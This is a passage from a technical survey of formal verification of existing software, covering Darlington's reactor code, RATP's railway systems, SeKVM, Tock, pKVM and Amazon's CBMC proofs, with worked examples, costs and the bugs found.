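Participants disagree about what the verification found. Dominic Chan of AECL, who led the work on the requirements tables, reported no major discrepancies. Parnas reported that the review found a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Craigen and colleagues concluded that the companies changed the code in a few places where safety was at issue. They mention the regulator's list of discrepancies but do not give a total.

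Kelly thought the exercise had not made the reactors any safer. He complained that it ignored the operating kernel, the compiler, timing and computer arithmetic, all of which belong to the trusted base. Rick Hohendorf of Ontario Hydro, who led the work on the code tables, was more positive. In his experience, nobody outside the development group ever examined the code closely, and producing the tables meant that someone had to.

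Wassyng and colleagues report that the licence allowed no changes to the software, because the regulator thought checking any change might require repeating the whole verification. The regulator also called for a redesign. Ontario Hydro therefore paid to verify the old software and then to replace it. Parnas believed that rewriting first would have reduced the verification time. Richard Taylor, who reviewed the work for the regulator, also thought the company should have rewritten the code, but suspected it might not have known how.

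### Redesigning the same software

Ontario Hydro spent the next few years on studies, a new standard for safety-critical software, and detailed procedures for each stage of the work. The redesign began with requirements written as function tables. The designers wrote most of the software design as function tables too, and the programmers followed set rules for turning the tables into code.

This split the original comparison into two smaller ones. Verifiers first checked the design against the requirements, then the code against the design. For the second check, a verifier again derived tables from the code without looking at the design. Since most of the code had come from tables, the derived tables were usually easy to match to the design. Wassyng and Lawford were pleasantly surprised by how straightforward this step became.

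Other changes removed particular obstacles to verification:

| Change in the redesign | What it saved |
|---|---|
| Each subprogram reads all its inputs, then does its calculations, then writes its outputs | Working out whether an input changed partway through |
| Separate modules handle the hardware | Reasoning about hardware details in the trip logic |
| Each likely change affects one module, or very few | Checking the whole system again after a change |
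| The proofs allow a constant to take any value in a stated range | A new proof when engineers adjust a value within that range |

The designers still had to divide up some calculations differently from the requirements. Suppose the requirements apply a function *f* and then *g*, but the code does only the first part of *f* in one module and everything else in another. No module then matches either function. The designers could write *f* as *f*₁ followed by *f*₂ and regroup the steps:

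(*f*₁ then *f*₂) then *g*  =  *f*₁ then (*f*₂ then *g*)

The verifier compares the first module with *f*₁ and the second with *f*₂ followed by *g*, and separately checks that the new tables match the original requirements. Ontario Hydro's designers prepared these tables as part of their design work. In the 1989 verification, the analysts had to find unplanned correspondences between the requirements and the code.

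The redesign made the rod system's program longer. The new version had about 40,000 lines in around 60 modules, while the developers had counted about 22,000 lines in the version that the regulator licensed. Both counts include comments. The benefit came from a better division of the work, not from the substantial reduction in code that advocates of restructuring had predicted.

Wassyng and Lawford say that putting information hiding into practice took about two years on the first attempt. Checking the design by hand was still so laborious that the project developed software to extract the tables and pass some of them to the theorem prover PVS. Mathematical requirements did not prevent every misunderstanding. In one case, the requirements specified no timing tolerance for an internal calculation. One group took this to mean that any timing was acceptable, while another thought no deviation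 was allowed, and the resulting design was not what the verifiers had expected.

Neither paper on the redesign gives its cost in money or person-years. Wassyng and colleagues still describe the new method as much more effective, and they object to judging the approach by the expensive first verification. Wassyng worked on both efforts as a consultant to the company, so he knew them well but was not neutral. A more concrete sign of improvement is that the regulator could now select and audit a slice of the finished system instead of going through the results for the whole program.

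### SACEM: finding the proof after the design

RATP's first experience was with SACEM, a system that prevents trains on line A of the Paris regional railway from going too fast or getting too close together. It reduced the interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two, which increased the line's capacity by 25% and made another line unnecessary. It entered service in 1988 and reached full capacity in 1989.

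The accounts differ on when the proofs began. GEC Alsthom, the lead contractor, told Craigen and colleagues that engineers had written preconditions and postconditions for each procedure by hand, using the only suitable method they knew of in 1982. Bonvoisin (2016), a manager at RATP, says in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* that on-site tests revealed unsafe behaviour after the normal validation had finished, and that experts then turned to proof. Both accounts may be accurate, since RATP did its own checks on what the contractors had delivered.

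RATP did not want to rely on specifications that someone might have copied from the code, so it had the software specified again, working backwards from the existing code and its contracts. This exposed 15 to 20 differences. Earlier hand proofs had also found bugs, some of them safety-critical. RATP's engineers said that the formal specification improved communication with users, but it came too late in the project for the users' answers to shape the original design.

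Craigen and colleagues report that the formal work took 120,000 hours for 9,000 lines of verified code. At 1,700 hours a year, that is about 70 person-years, twice the reported labour at Darlington. They put the whole program at 15,000 lines, but *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) gives more than 60,000, so the verified share is uncertain. GEC Alsthom said the formal work saved nothing on testing, and concluded that refining a specification into code during development could be more efficient.

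### Line 14: building by refinement

RATP tried this on Line 14, the city's first driverless metro line. It paid for the development of a tool called Atelier B in 1993, and in 1995 required the supplier, Matra Transport, to use the B method for the software that protects the trains. The method's inventor, Jean-Raymond Abrial, had been one of the experts on SACEM. *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (Valancogne, 2012) attributes the railways' early adoption of B partly to the difficulties of SACEM.

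In the B method, engineers start with an abstract model of the data, the properties it must always satisfy, and the operations on it. They add detail in one or more refinement steps until a tool can translate the model into ordinary code. At each step, another tool generates proof obligations, statements someone must prove to show the new version is consistent with the previous one.

A simplified example is an operation that decides how far a train may go. The track has sections numbered up to *N*, and the train is in section *p*. The abstract operation may return any section *r* that satisfies

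*p* ≤ *r* ≤ *N*, and every section from *p* + 1 to *r* is free.

The engineer then supplies an algorithm that sets *r* to *p* and keeps adding one to *r* while *r* is below *N* and section *r* + 1 is free. The required condition also works as the loop invariant. It holds at the start because there are no sections between *p* + 1 and *p*, and each pass adds only a section that the program has just found to be free.

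As with seL4's scheduler, this specification also permits a useless program, one that always returns *p* and never lets the train leave.

For Line 14, the developers wrote about 110,000 lines of B, from which they generated 86,000 lines of Ada. Despite the proof, RATP tested the finished software as part of the operator's own validation, which Boulanger and Gallardo describe in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*. Bonvoisin reports that the software needed no modification in the 18 years after the line opened in 1998. That is a strong record for an operator to report, but it doesn't show how much of it is due to B rather than to careful requirements and testing.

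The published effort figures come from other B projects. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, describes one that generated 158,000 lines of Ada. People had to help prove only 3.3% of its 43,610 proof obligations, or about 1,440, which took 4.6 person-months. For a train-control system on New York's Canarsie line, the post reports that four people spent seven months formalising the requirements, while refinement, interactive proof and functional testing each took nine person-months. Half the effort therefore went into formalising the requirements, the same task that held up the PikeOS team.

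B's limits also make it easier to use for train control than for a kernel. According to RATP slides hosted by Atelier B (2001), B applies only to sequential code that cannot be interrupted, and does not cover real-time behaviour or low-level system software. These excluded areas were among the hardest parts of PikeOS and Hyper-V to verify.

### PERF: a formal model recovered from the code

RATP could not require B from then on, because European procurement rules obliged it to accept other methods that suppliers could show to be equivalent. Some suppliers developed their software without proof. RATP first gave two of them, Ansaldo and Thales, tools to verify their finished products. In 2010 it began doing such proofs itself, under the name PERF ("Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model").

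The procedure has four steps:

1. A translator converts the supplier's source code or design model into a formal model that shows how the software's state changes from one cycle to the next.
2. RATP's engineers write the safety requirements formally, together with their assumptions about the trains, track and other equipment.
3. A proof engine tries to show that the model can never violate the requirements under those assumptions.
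4. If it finds a violation, it produces a counterexample. An engineer then works out whether the software is wrong or an assumption or requirement needs correction.

Dmitrieva (2014), in *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP*, lists the main techniques in the third step as SAT solving and *k*-induction. A SAT solver looks for values that make a formula of true-or-false variables true, so if the formula describes a violation and no such values exist, the violation is impossible. *k*-induction extends this to any number of cycles. The engine has to establish two facts:

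- The requirement holds in the first *k* cycles.
- Whenever it holds in *k* cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one.

Suppose a controller stores two speed limits, uses one in each cycle, and then swaps them. Both start at 80 or less, and the limit in use must never exceed 80. With *k* = 1 the proof fails, because it assumes only that the current limit is at most 80, and the controller uses the other limit next. With *k* = 2 it succeeds, because any two consecutive cycles use both limits. An engineer could instead have supplied the invariant that both stored limits are at most 80, but *k*-induction makes this unnecessary.

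The match between the model and the code depends on the translator. An automatic translator avoids the slips people make when writing tables by hand, but it can have bugs, and Bonvoisin describes no proof that it preserves the code's meaning. Dmitrieva also lists proof certification, but this checks the engine's reasoning about the model and would not detect a faulty translation. As with SDV's model of the Windows kernel, leaving out real behaviour is the more dangerous mistake because it produces no false alarm to investigate. Darlington had a different safeguard. Taylor redid many of the proofs himself and questioned the companies when his results differed from theirs.

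Dmitrieva says PERF covers application software and configuration data but not low-level software. RATP also proves only selected safety requirements, so the rest of the program's behaviour may still be wrong.

Within that scope, Bonvoisin reports that every use had revealed unsafe bugs that the suppliers' validation had missed, and that engineers could fix them before the system entered service. A first application cost about as much as conventional assessment, largely because RATP had to adapt its tools to the supplier's methods. Later versions were much cheaper to check, and replacing validation tests with proof cut the overall validation workload by about 25%. These are an operator's claims about its own method, and Bonvoisin gives no count of the bugs or breakdown of the costs.

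Slides by Halchin (2019) list ten projects on which RATP had used PERF and describe the method as independent of the supplier's development process. *B-PERFect* explains that RATP independently assesses all safety-critical software before deploying it on its network, and uses PERF wherever possible. The method already worked on Ada, C and SCADE (a graphical design language for control software), and the paper proposes extending it to software built with B.

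### How much of the improvement came from building for proof

The people responsible at both Darlington and RATP tried verifying finished software and designing software for proof, and they preferred the second. But neither pair of projects shows how much easier that design makes verification, because the later team in each pair had the earlier team's knowledge.

The team that first verified the Darlington software had to invent much of its method as it worked, including how to apply function tables to code and how to compare hundreds of them. The redesign team started with that method, precise requirements from 1989, people who had already used both, and a theorem prover for some of the checks. Verifying another finished program in 1995, instead of redesigning this one, would probably also have cost Ontario Hydro less than the first verification.

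The two Paris systems did similar jobs but were different programs, and SACEM's engineers worked largely by hand. Atelier B was developed for Line 14 as a direct result of their experience. Comparing 70 person-years for SACEM with under five person-months of interactive proof on a later project therefore exaggerates the advantage of B. The smaller figure also leaves out specification, refinement and tool development.

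PERF gives some indication of how much difference better tools make on their own. RATP's engineers use it on finished code that they did not write, yet their first proof on a new system costs no more than an ordinary assessment. Such tools would almost certainly have made Darlington's late verification cheaper. It would still have been a larger task than a PERF proof, because the regulator wanted evidence that the code matched all its requirements and did nothing more, whereas PERF can leave unproved any behaviour that does not affect the chosen safety properties.

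## KVM, Tock and pKVM: changing or specifying a kernel already in use

An owner who cannot verify an existing kernel as it stands, and does not want to replace it, has other options. Researchers have tried three of them on widely used systems. A group at Columbia University split KVM, Linux's hypervisor, so that only a small part needed a proof. A team mostly from the University of California San Diego proved that Tock, an embedded operating system, isolates its applications from one another, and redesigned the code that made the proof difficult. Researchers at the University of Cambridge left pKVM, Android's hypervisor, almost unchanged and wrote a precise specification that runs alongside it and checks its behavior.

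### Splitting KVM in two

KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux. Cloud companies use it to run many customers' systems, called guests, on one computer. KVM and Linux together have more than two million lines of code, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in that code may gain access to every guest's data.

In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) observed that many parts of a hypervisor, such as the code that schedules guests or emulates a network card, can be wrong without exposing anyone's data, as long as other code controls access to memory. They built SeKVM by moving this control into a small core called KCore and leaving the rest of KVM, along with Linux itself, in a part called KServ.

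Arm processors have a privilege level for hypervisors above the one for ordinary kernels. KCore runs at the higher level and KServ at the lower one. KCore also controls the page tables, which tell the hardware which memory each guest and KServ may use. It keeps a record of who owns each page of memory, and when a guest needs a new page, the two parts cooperate as follows:

1. The processor switches to KCore, which saves the guest's registers where KServ cannot read them and then passes the request on.
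2. KServ chooses a page, using Linux's own memory management, and proposes it.
3. KCore checks that the page does not already belong to KCore or another guest, and that no device under KServ's control can reach it.
4. KCore removes the page from KServ's page table, adds it to the guest's, and resumes the guest.

When a guest gives up a page, KCore fills it with zeros before KServ can use it again. A hostile KServ can propose a bad page, but KCore will reject it. KServ can still stop running a guest, which the proof does not rule out. The proof also assumes that guests encrypt their own disk and network traffic, which KServ handles.

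### What the team proved about guests' data

The security property is called noninterference. Let *V*(σ, *p*) be the part of the machine's state σ that is private to *p*, where *p* is either a guest or KServ. Two states look the same to *p* if *V*(σ₁, *p*) = *V*(σ₂, *p*). The team proved:

If two states look the same to *p* and the machine takes a step from each, the resulting states also look the same to *p*.

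Suppose a guest stores a password in one of its private pages, and consider two runs that differ only in that password. KServ's private state does not include the page, so it is the same in both runs at the start. By induction it stays the same, so KServ cannot learn the password. A similar argument with the guest as *p* shows that KServ and the other guests cannot tamper with the guest's private data.

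Taken strictly, this property would rule out useful features. If the guest encrypts its password and passes the result to KServ to send over the network, KServ receives different bytes in the two runs. Li and colleagues therefore replace deliberately released data in their specification with values from a "data oracle", a function that depends only on the reader's state, so the two runs look the same again. The proof assumes that whatever a guest chooses to release is safe to release.

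To extend the result from KCore to the whole hypervisor, the team first proved that KCore's code refines a specification of its interface. They then proved that noninterference holds for this specification even if KServ and the guests do anything the hardware permits. The proof does not rely on KServ's code, so it holds even if that code is buggy or an attacker controls it. seL4 similarly isolated untrusted software on the HACMS helicopter, but in SeKVM the boundary between trusted and untrusted code lies inside the hypervisor itself.

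### A leak that lasts for one instruction

On a machine with several processors, a refinement proof can miss a leak even when the code produces the right final result. Li and colleagues give the example of two functions that should connect a guest's address to physical page *n*:

| Correct function | Faulty function |
|---|---|
| Take the lock | Take the lock |
| | Connect the address to page *n* + 1 |
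| Connect the address to page *n* | Connect the address to page *n* |
| Release the lock | Release the lock |

Both functions leave the page table in the same state, and the lock keeps KCore's other code out while they run, so earlier refinement methods would have treated them as equivalent. But the hardware that translates addresses does not check software locks. If page *n* + 1 belongs to another guest, a program on a second processor can read that guest's data before the faulty function corrects the entry.

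The team therefore required each proof to account for everything the hardware could observe while the function ran. With the correct function, the hardware can observe the old entry and then page *n*. The faulty function also lets it observe page *n* + 1, which the specification does not allow, so the proof fails.

### How much of KVM the proof covers

Restructuring KVM took one person-year and the proofs in Coq took two. The line counts were:

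| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Changes to existing KVM code in KServ | 1,500 |
| Code in KCore taken from KVM | 500 |
| New code in KCore | 3,300 |
| Cryptographic library that others had already verified | 10,100 |
| Specifications and proofs in Coq | 32,700 |

Columbia Engineering's *SeKVM* describes the system as KVM "with some small changes". This is a fair description of the changes to the old code, but nearly 90% of KCore, excluding its library, was new, and the team could write it in a form that suited the proof. For example, they replaced a recursive page-table search with a loop because their method could not handle recursion. SeKVM is closer to a small core verified from scratch, with the legacy hypervisor running under its control, than to a proof of legacy code.

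The bugs the team describes were in its own earlier versions. In one case, KServ could offer a guest a large page made up of 512 ordinary ones, and KCore checked the ownership of only the first. The team found most of the bugs during the noninterference proofs. The refinement proofs had not exposed them because the code matched a specification that was itself insecure.

Basic operations such as entering and leaving the hypervisor became 17% to 28% slower. For most real workloads, including web servers and databases, SeKVM performed about as well as ordinary KVM and had less than 10% overhead compared with running directly on the hardware. Sending large amounts of data slowed down the most, because the guest had to call KCore to share each packet.

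The trusted base includes Coq, the compiler and the hardware model. The team did not formally connect its proofs about C to its proofs about assembly, or either set to the library's proofs. It also excluded side channels, such as timing, which reveal secrets indirectly. A companion paper by Li, Li and colleagues (2021), *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor*, models the hardware at different levels of detail for different layers of the software.

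The Columbia group built SeKVM from Linux 4.18 and does not report that KVM's maintainers adopted it. In principle, the split makes updates easier, because developers can change anything in KServ without affecting the proof. But anyone who wants a newer Linux must port the 1,500 lines of changes to it, and any new feature that needs direct access to guests' data must go into KCore and requires a new proof.

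### Refinement types in Tock

Tock is an operating system for microcontrollers, the small processors in devices such as security chips. Google and Microsoft use it in security hardware, and according to *Tock* (2026), it secures 10 million computers. Its developers wrote the kernel in Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error.

Rust cannot protect Tock's kernel from applications, which may be written in C or any other language. Instead of page tables, Tock's processors have a simpler device, the memory protection unit, in which the kernel lists the few regions of memory that the current application may use. The kernel must set up the unit correctly each time it starts or resumes an application.

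In *TickTock*, Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that it does, using Flux, which adds refinement types to Rust. A refinement type adds a logical condition to an ordinary type, such as requiring a whole number to be less than 100. Like SPARK and VCC, Flux uses an automatic solver to prove these conditions.

In Tock, each application has a block of memory. The application uses the lower part, and the kernel keeps its own data about the application at the top. Suppose the block starts at address *s* and has size *n*, the application's part ends at *a*, and the kernel's part begins at *k*. The team gave the record that holds these values the condition

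*s* ≤ *a* < *k* ≤ *s* + *n*.

Now consider a simplified function that lets an application move the end of its memory to a new address *a′*. The function checks that *s* ≤ *a′* and *a′* < *k*, stores *a′* in place of *a* if both are true, and otherwise refuses. Flux has to show that the record still satisfies its condition after the change, which means proving:

If *s* ≤ *a* < *k* ≤ *s* + *n*, *s* ≤ *a′* and *a′* < *k*, then *s* ≤ *a′* < *k* ≤ *s* + *n*.

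This is true, so Flux accepts the function. If the programmer had written *a′* ≤ *k* by mistake, the statement would be false when *a′* = *k*, and Flux would report an error. The programmer could also move the check out of the function by putting both conditions in the refinement type of the parameter *a′*, as a precondition. In either case, the programmer writes the condition on the record once, and Flux enforces it wherever code creates or changes such a record.

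### How applications could reach the kernel's memory

The team found seven bugs, six of which broke the isolation between applications and the kernel or each other. One bug came from how the hardware rounds sizes. On these Arm processors, the size of each memory region must be a power of two, and the kernel can switch each eighth of a region on or off.

Suppose an application requests 3,000 bytes and the kernel needs 1,096 for its own data. The total is 4,096, already a power of two, so Tock reserves exactly that much and covers it with two regions of 2,048 bytes. Each region is divided into eight pieces of 256 bytes, and the application needs 12 of these pieces, which give it access to 3,072 bytes. But the kernel's data begins after byte 3,000, so the application can also read and change the first 72 bytes of it. Tock's developers had added a check for this kind of overlap, but it was not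 sufficient. Rust's compiler could not catch the mistake, because it was in how the kernel configured the hardware.

Another bug was a missing step in the assembly code that switches to an application. The code could leave the processor in privileged mode, which would let the application bypass the memory protection unit. The bug that did not break isolation allowed a malicious application to crash the kernel. The application could request an invalid memory size and make the kernel subtract one from zero, producing an enormous number.

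### Redesigning the allocation code

Tock's original allocation function worked out where the application's memory ended and the kernel's began, but returned only the start and size of the whole block. The calling code had to recalculate the boundary and could get a different answer from the one in the hardware. The team could not even state the property it wanted to prove, because the function's result did not include the boundary.

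They first changed the function to return the full layout. When they added the condition that the two parts must not overlap, Flux rejected the code. They spent many hours working out why, then used Flux to confirm a fix. These small changes made the old design provable, but the code was still hard to follow, and Flux took almost five minutes to check this one function.

In the new design, the kernel calls separate, hardware-specific code, which returns regions that cover at least the memory the application needs. In the example above, that code might return regions covering 3,072 bytes, and the kernel would place its own data after them. Only the hardware-specific code has to handle powers of two and eighths of regions, so the same proof about the rest of the kernel works for both Arm and RISC-V processors. The time to check the kernel, excluding interrupts, fell from 5 minutes 19 seconds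 to 36 seconds.

The redesign also removed repeated calculations, which made some operations faster:

| Operation | Tock, cycles | TickTock, cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate kernel data for an application | 1,290 | 641 |
| Change the size of an application's memory | 1,079 | 845 |
| Set up the memory protection unit | 91 | 98 |
| Create a process | 634,137 | 638,545 |
| Switch from an application to the kernel and back | 32,640 | 32,740 |

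Simplifying code for proof had badly slowed UCLA's kernel, but in Tock the code that was hard to prove correct was also doing unnecessary work. In one test, however, the new allocator left 5.6% of an application's memory block unused, compared with 3.1% in Tock.

TickTock has about 3,600 lines of specification for 22,000 lines of Rust, or one for every six. SeKVM needed almost nine lines of Coq for each line of KCore, but its proofs included KCore's functional correctness. TickTock's proof covers only memory isolation, so a driver or the scheduler could still behave incorrectly. Flux also accepted 125 of the 2,581 functions without checking their code. Fourteen of these state mathematical facts that the automatic solver could not prove, so the team proved them separately in the proof assistant Lean. The proof for interrupts covers only one family of Arm processors and applies to a Rust model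 of the assembly code.

The public repository for PLSysSec's *TickTock* describes it as a fork, a separate copy of Tock with its own changes. A timeline in Tock (2025) lists "Verified Isolation" as a milestone, so the Tock community clearly took an interest, but the main version may not include the redesign. While the two remain separate, someone has to transfer each relevant change from Tock to TickTock, and the proof does not apply to devices running ordinary Tock.

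If the maintainers adopted the verified version, they could check the whole project in about three minutes after every change. Others are adding proofs to different parts of Tock. The agenda for the TockWorld 8 meeting lists a talk by Samir Rashid of UCSD on using Verus, another prover for Rust, to verify Tock's virtual alarms.

### Checking pKVM while it runs

Google developed pKVM (protected KVM) to keep Android's kernel and the virtual machines on a phone from interfering with one another. It has been in use since Android 13. Like KCore, it is a small hypervisor that controls memory and leaves scheduling and devices to Linux, so it already has the kind of division that the Columbia team had to create. But Google's programmers wrote its 11,000 lines without proof in mind.

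In *Ghost in the Android Shell*, Memarian, Simner and colleagues (2025) wrote a specification for pKVM's existing code in consultation with its developers. The specification is a C program, so the developers can read it and run it with their usual tools. It serves as a test oracle, used to check whether the result of a test is correct.

The oracle works on a simplified copy of the hypervisor's state. A real page table is a tree with up to four levels and 512 entries in each table. The simplified copy just lists ranges of addresses, the memory they lead to, and the permissions. Here is how the oracle checks a call in which Android shares a page of memory with pKVM:

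1. When the call begins, extra code records the caller's registers, which identify the page.
2. pKVM locks Android's page table and its own. As it takes each lock, the extra code records a simplified copy of that table.
3. pKVM carries out the call.
4. Just before pKVM releases each lock, the extra code records the table again. At the end of the call, it records the registers.
5. The specification calculates the correct result from the earlier records. If only Android had access to the page, each table should gain an entry for it and the call should report success. Otherwise the tables should stay the same and the call should report an error.
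6. The oracle compares this with what pKVM did. Any part of the recorded state that the specification did not expect to change must be the same as before.

The extra code records a table only while pKVM holds the table's lock, because other processors could be changing it at any other time. The specification also has to allow many calls to return an out-of-memory error at any time, because whether pKVM runs out of memory depends on internal details that its developers may change. The oracle would therefore not detect one of these calls reporting the error wrongly.

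### What the specification found

The researchers wrote 41 tests by hand and built a generator for random ones. Completely random calls would soon crash Android by taking away memory it was using, so the generator tracks memory ownership and avoids calls that would probably cause a crash. It made about 200,000 calls an hour, in runs of up to 24 hours.

The project found five bugs in pKVM. Google's developers acknowledged all of them and had fixed four by the time the paper appeared. One would have let a malicious Android kernel overwrite memory with zeros. Another could have allowed unchecked access to hardware on devices with a very large amount of memory.

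The researchers found only one of the five bugs by running the specification. In that case, Android could change its own memory mappings while pKVM was handling a page fault, which might crash the hypervisor. They found the other four while reading the code closely enough to specify it. Random testing also exposed nine errors in the specification. As with Get_Line, much of the benefit seems to have come from writing the specification, although five bugs in one hypervisor are a small sample.

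The work took about one person-year, compared with roughly 30 for developing pKVM. The specification and its supporting code come to about 14,000 lines, more than the hypervisor, but only 2,600 describe what the calls should do. With the checks on, the handwritten tests took 11.5 times as long, which is acceptable for testing but not on a customer's phone.

### What testing leaves unchecked

A full day of random testing at 200,000 calls an hour covers 4.8 million calls. A single 64-bit argument has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and the result of a call also depends on what came before it, so the oracle never checks most possible runs.

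The oracle can also miss an error in a run that it does check. It looks at a page table when pKVM takes the lock and again just before pKVM releases it. If pKVM contained the faulty function from the SeKVM example, the wrong entry would appear and disappear between these checks, and the oracle would accept the result. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware might observe such intermediate changes and think further instrumentation could detect them.

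The checks also don't cover devices, a few calls that release and retake their locks partway through, or whether every call eventually finishes. Because the checks run inside the hypervisor, a bug in pKVM could in theory damage the simplified copy and hide itself, though the researchers consider this unlikely.

In separate work, researchers at Cambridge verified one part of pKVM, its buddy allocator, which hands out memory in blocks and splits or joins them as needed. They used CN, a tool that adds refinement types to C. An allocator is a good candidate for verification because it is fairly self-contained and much of the hypervisor relies on it. Memarian and colleagues include CN among tools that need less specialist skill than a proof assistant but are still hard for ordinary developers to adopt.

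### Keeping up with Android

Google fixed bugs that the project reported, but the specification itself is in the researchers' own public copy of the Linux source. They have moved it through several versions of Android and were working on Android 15 in early 2025. What the calls do changes little from one release to the next, but two changes to pKVM's internals caused extra work:

| Change in pKVM | Effect on the specification |
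|---|---|
| A new allocator for the hypervisor's own data | New calls to specify, different arguments for some old ones, and looser rules even for unrelated calls |
| A separate lock for each virtual processor, so that more calls can run at once | The team had to divide the simplified state in the same way |

The researchers can make such repairs gradually. Each part of the specification can return no answer for a particular case, and the oracle then skips that case and checks the others. In a proof about a whole kernel, by contrast, a broken step leaves the final theorem unproved until someone repairs that step.

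## Amazon: proofs added to libraries in service, and an engine replaced

Outside researchers did most of the verification work on KVM, Tock and pKVM, and much of it remains in separate copies of the code. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, employs its own verification engineers, who can change the code that customers run. They and their contractors added proofs to the existing code of several C libraries. The engineers also replaced the engine that decides who may access what in Amazon's cloud, writing a new program with a proof.

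### Turning a function into one formula

AWS C Common is an open-source library of basic data structures, such as lists and hash tables, that other AWS libraries depend on. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook et al., 2020) describes how a small team used CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, to prove key parts of the library memory-safe in 2019. CBMC translates a function and everything it calls into a single formula, whereas SLAM started with a simplified driver and added facts until it reached an answer.

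The function below is simpler than those in the library. It reads byte *i* of a buffer, if the buffer holds that many bytes.

```
bool get_byte(struct buffer *b, size_t i, uint8_t *out) {
    if (i < b->length) {
        *out = b->data[i];
        return true;
    }
    return false;
}
```

To check it, the user writes a proof harness, a short C program that sets up the inputs and calls the function:

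```
void get_byte_harness() {
    struct buffer b;                  /* any length and capacity */
    size_t i;                         /* any number */
    uint8_t out;
    b.data = malloc(b.capacity);
    assume(b.data != NULL);
    assume(b.length <= b.capacity);
    bool ok = get_byte(&b, i, &out);
    assert(ok == (i < b.length));
}
```

This looks like an ordinary unit test, except that a test would pick particular values for the length, the capacity and *i*. The harness leaves them open and only rules out combinations that break an assumption. CBMC checks the assertion in the last line and adds checks of its own, including one that every memory access stays inside allocated memory. It then looks for a run in which all the assumptions hold and some check fails. For the read in get_byte, with *n* for the length and *c* for the capacity, such a run needs numbers that satisfy

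*n* ≤ *c* and *i* < *n* and *i* ≥ *c*.

The first condition comes from the harness, the second from the function's if-statement, and the third means the read falls outside the buffer. No numbers satisfy all three conditions, because the first two make *i* smaller than *c*.

CBMC leaves this reasoning to a SAT solver, as PERF does, and so has to express each number as true-or-false bits. If *i* and *n* had just two bits each, *i*₁*i*₀ and *n*₁*n*₀, then *i* < *n* would become:

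(*i*₁ = 0 and *n*₁ = 1), or (*i*₁ = *n*₁ and *i*₀ = 0 and *n*₀ = 1).

Numbers in the actual library have 32 or 64 bits, so the formula is larger. If the solver finds that no values satisfy it, no run that meets the assumptions can fail a check. If the programmer had written *i* <= *length*, the solver could return *i* = *n* = *c* = 4, and CBMC would turn these values into a step-by-step run that reads past the end. The solver would also find a failure if the user left out the assumption *n* ≤ *c*, for example with *c* = 0, *n* = 1 and *i* = 0. In that case the function is correct, and the run shows the user which precondition is missing. CBMC can also run out of time or memory and give no answer.

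CBMC needs a limit on how many times a loop can run. Suppose another function clears a buffer one byte at a time. With a limit of eight, CBMC replaces the loop with eight copies of its body, followed by a check that the loop has finished. If the harness allows only buffers of up to eight bytes, the check succeeds and the proof covers every such buffer. If the harness allows nine bytes, the check fails, so the user knows that the limit is too low. The AWS team always turned this check on, so CBMC did not silently cut any run short. The proof is still bounded wherever the harness has to limit the size of the input, as the CBMC starter kit's *CBMC quick start* points out.

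Because CBMC works with exact bits, it can also catch overflow, which Microsoft's SDV missed because it treated integers as unlimited. If a 32-bit program creates a list of 2²⁸ + 1 16-byte items, for example, the list needs 2³² + 16 bytes. The multiplication keeps only the last 32 bits and gives 16, so the program reserves space for one item. Chong and colleagues found ten overflow problems in AWS C Common, and extensive testing had missed many of them.

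### Getting the developers to write specifications

Nobody had a specification for AWS C Common, and the programmers mostly carried the rules for each data structure in their heads. The verification team began with the simplest condition it could think of for each structure and refined it until the developers accepted it and all the tests passed. For lists, it ended up with four requirements:

- The number of items times the size of an item does not overflow.
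- The list has at least that many bytes of memory.
- Its pointer leads to memory of the stated size, or is null if that size is zero.
- The size of an item is not zero.

The third requirement took a long discussion. Some developers thought the pointer of an empty list could have any value, while others insisted it must be null. The PikeOS team had similar questions about what its kernel was meant to do, but had to ask people at another company.

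Chong and colleagues credit four practices for the project's results. The team wrote specifications in C, inside the library's source files. It wrote harnesses that any developer could read as tests. It stored the proofs with the code and reran them whenever someone proposed a change, displaying the results next to those of the ordinary tests. When it found a bug, it sent the developers a fix instead of a bug report.

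Because the specifications are written in C, AWS could also put the same conditions into the functions as run-time assertions, which are active in tests and debugging. Each function is proved separately, using a harness that assumes the function's precondition holds, so the proof doesn't cover callers that violate it. With the assertions in place, every test of the library, or of other software that uses it, also checks whether real callers meet the precondition. The assertions soon exposed faulty test cases in another AWS library. A drawback of writing specifications in C is that some properties are awkward or impossible to express.

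At first the developers asked for help specifying new features, but later they began writing contracts themselves, and by August 2019 they had added 89. They also reviewed the proofs. In 13 places they confirmed that an overflow was deliberate and harmless, and the verification team marked it as such.

One full-time engineer and two interns specified and verified 171 entry points, functions that other code can call, in 24 weeks. An earlier summary of *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* adds that they had predicted 25. If all three worked throughout, this comes to about 1.4 person-years. The average harness had only 20 lines of code, since CBMC does not need loop invariants. The team reported 83 problems and repaired all of them:

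| Cause | Problems |
|---|---|
| Following a null pointer | 57 |
| Wrong behaviour | 11 |
| Integer overflow | 10 |
| Other memory errors | 5 |

The team rated only two of these as high severity, both overflows, and 50 as low. But the median time from report to repair was five days, which would have been hard to match if the developers had received a list of 83 complaints.

The proofs cover memory safety and some other undefined behaviour (operations whose result the C language does not define, such as division by zero). They do not show that a hash table returns the right item, and they exclude functions that use concurrency. The library stayed in service while the verifiers changed its code. They fixed bugs and split up the hash-table code to make it easier to verify, and two of them became the third and fifth most active contributors to the library. Chong and colleagues end by saying they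 had not solved the problem of who would keep the proofs up to date once the verification team moved to other projects.

### Rerunning cryptographic proofs after every change

Amazon's s2n library implements TLS, the protocol that protects most web connections. It is a borderline case of legacy code, because Amazon wrote it as a smaller alternative to OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library. *Verifying Amazon's s2n Library*, by Joey Dodds of Galois, gives its size as 6,000 lines, compared with 70,000 for TLS in OpenSSL. Amazon hired Galois to prove parts of s2n correct. The code was compact and tidy, but Galois could not make substantial changes to it, and Amazon's developers kept changing it during and after the proof.

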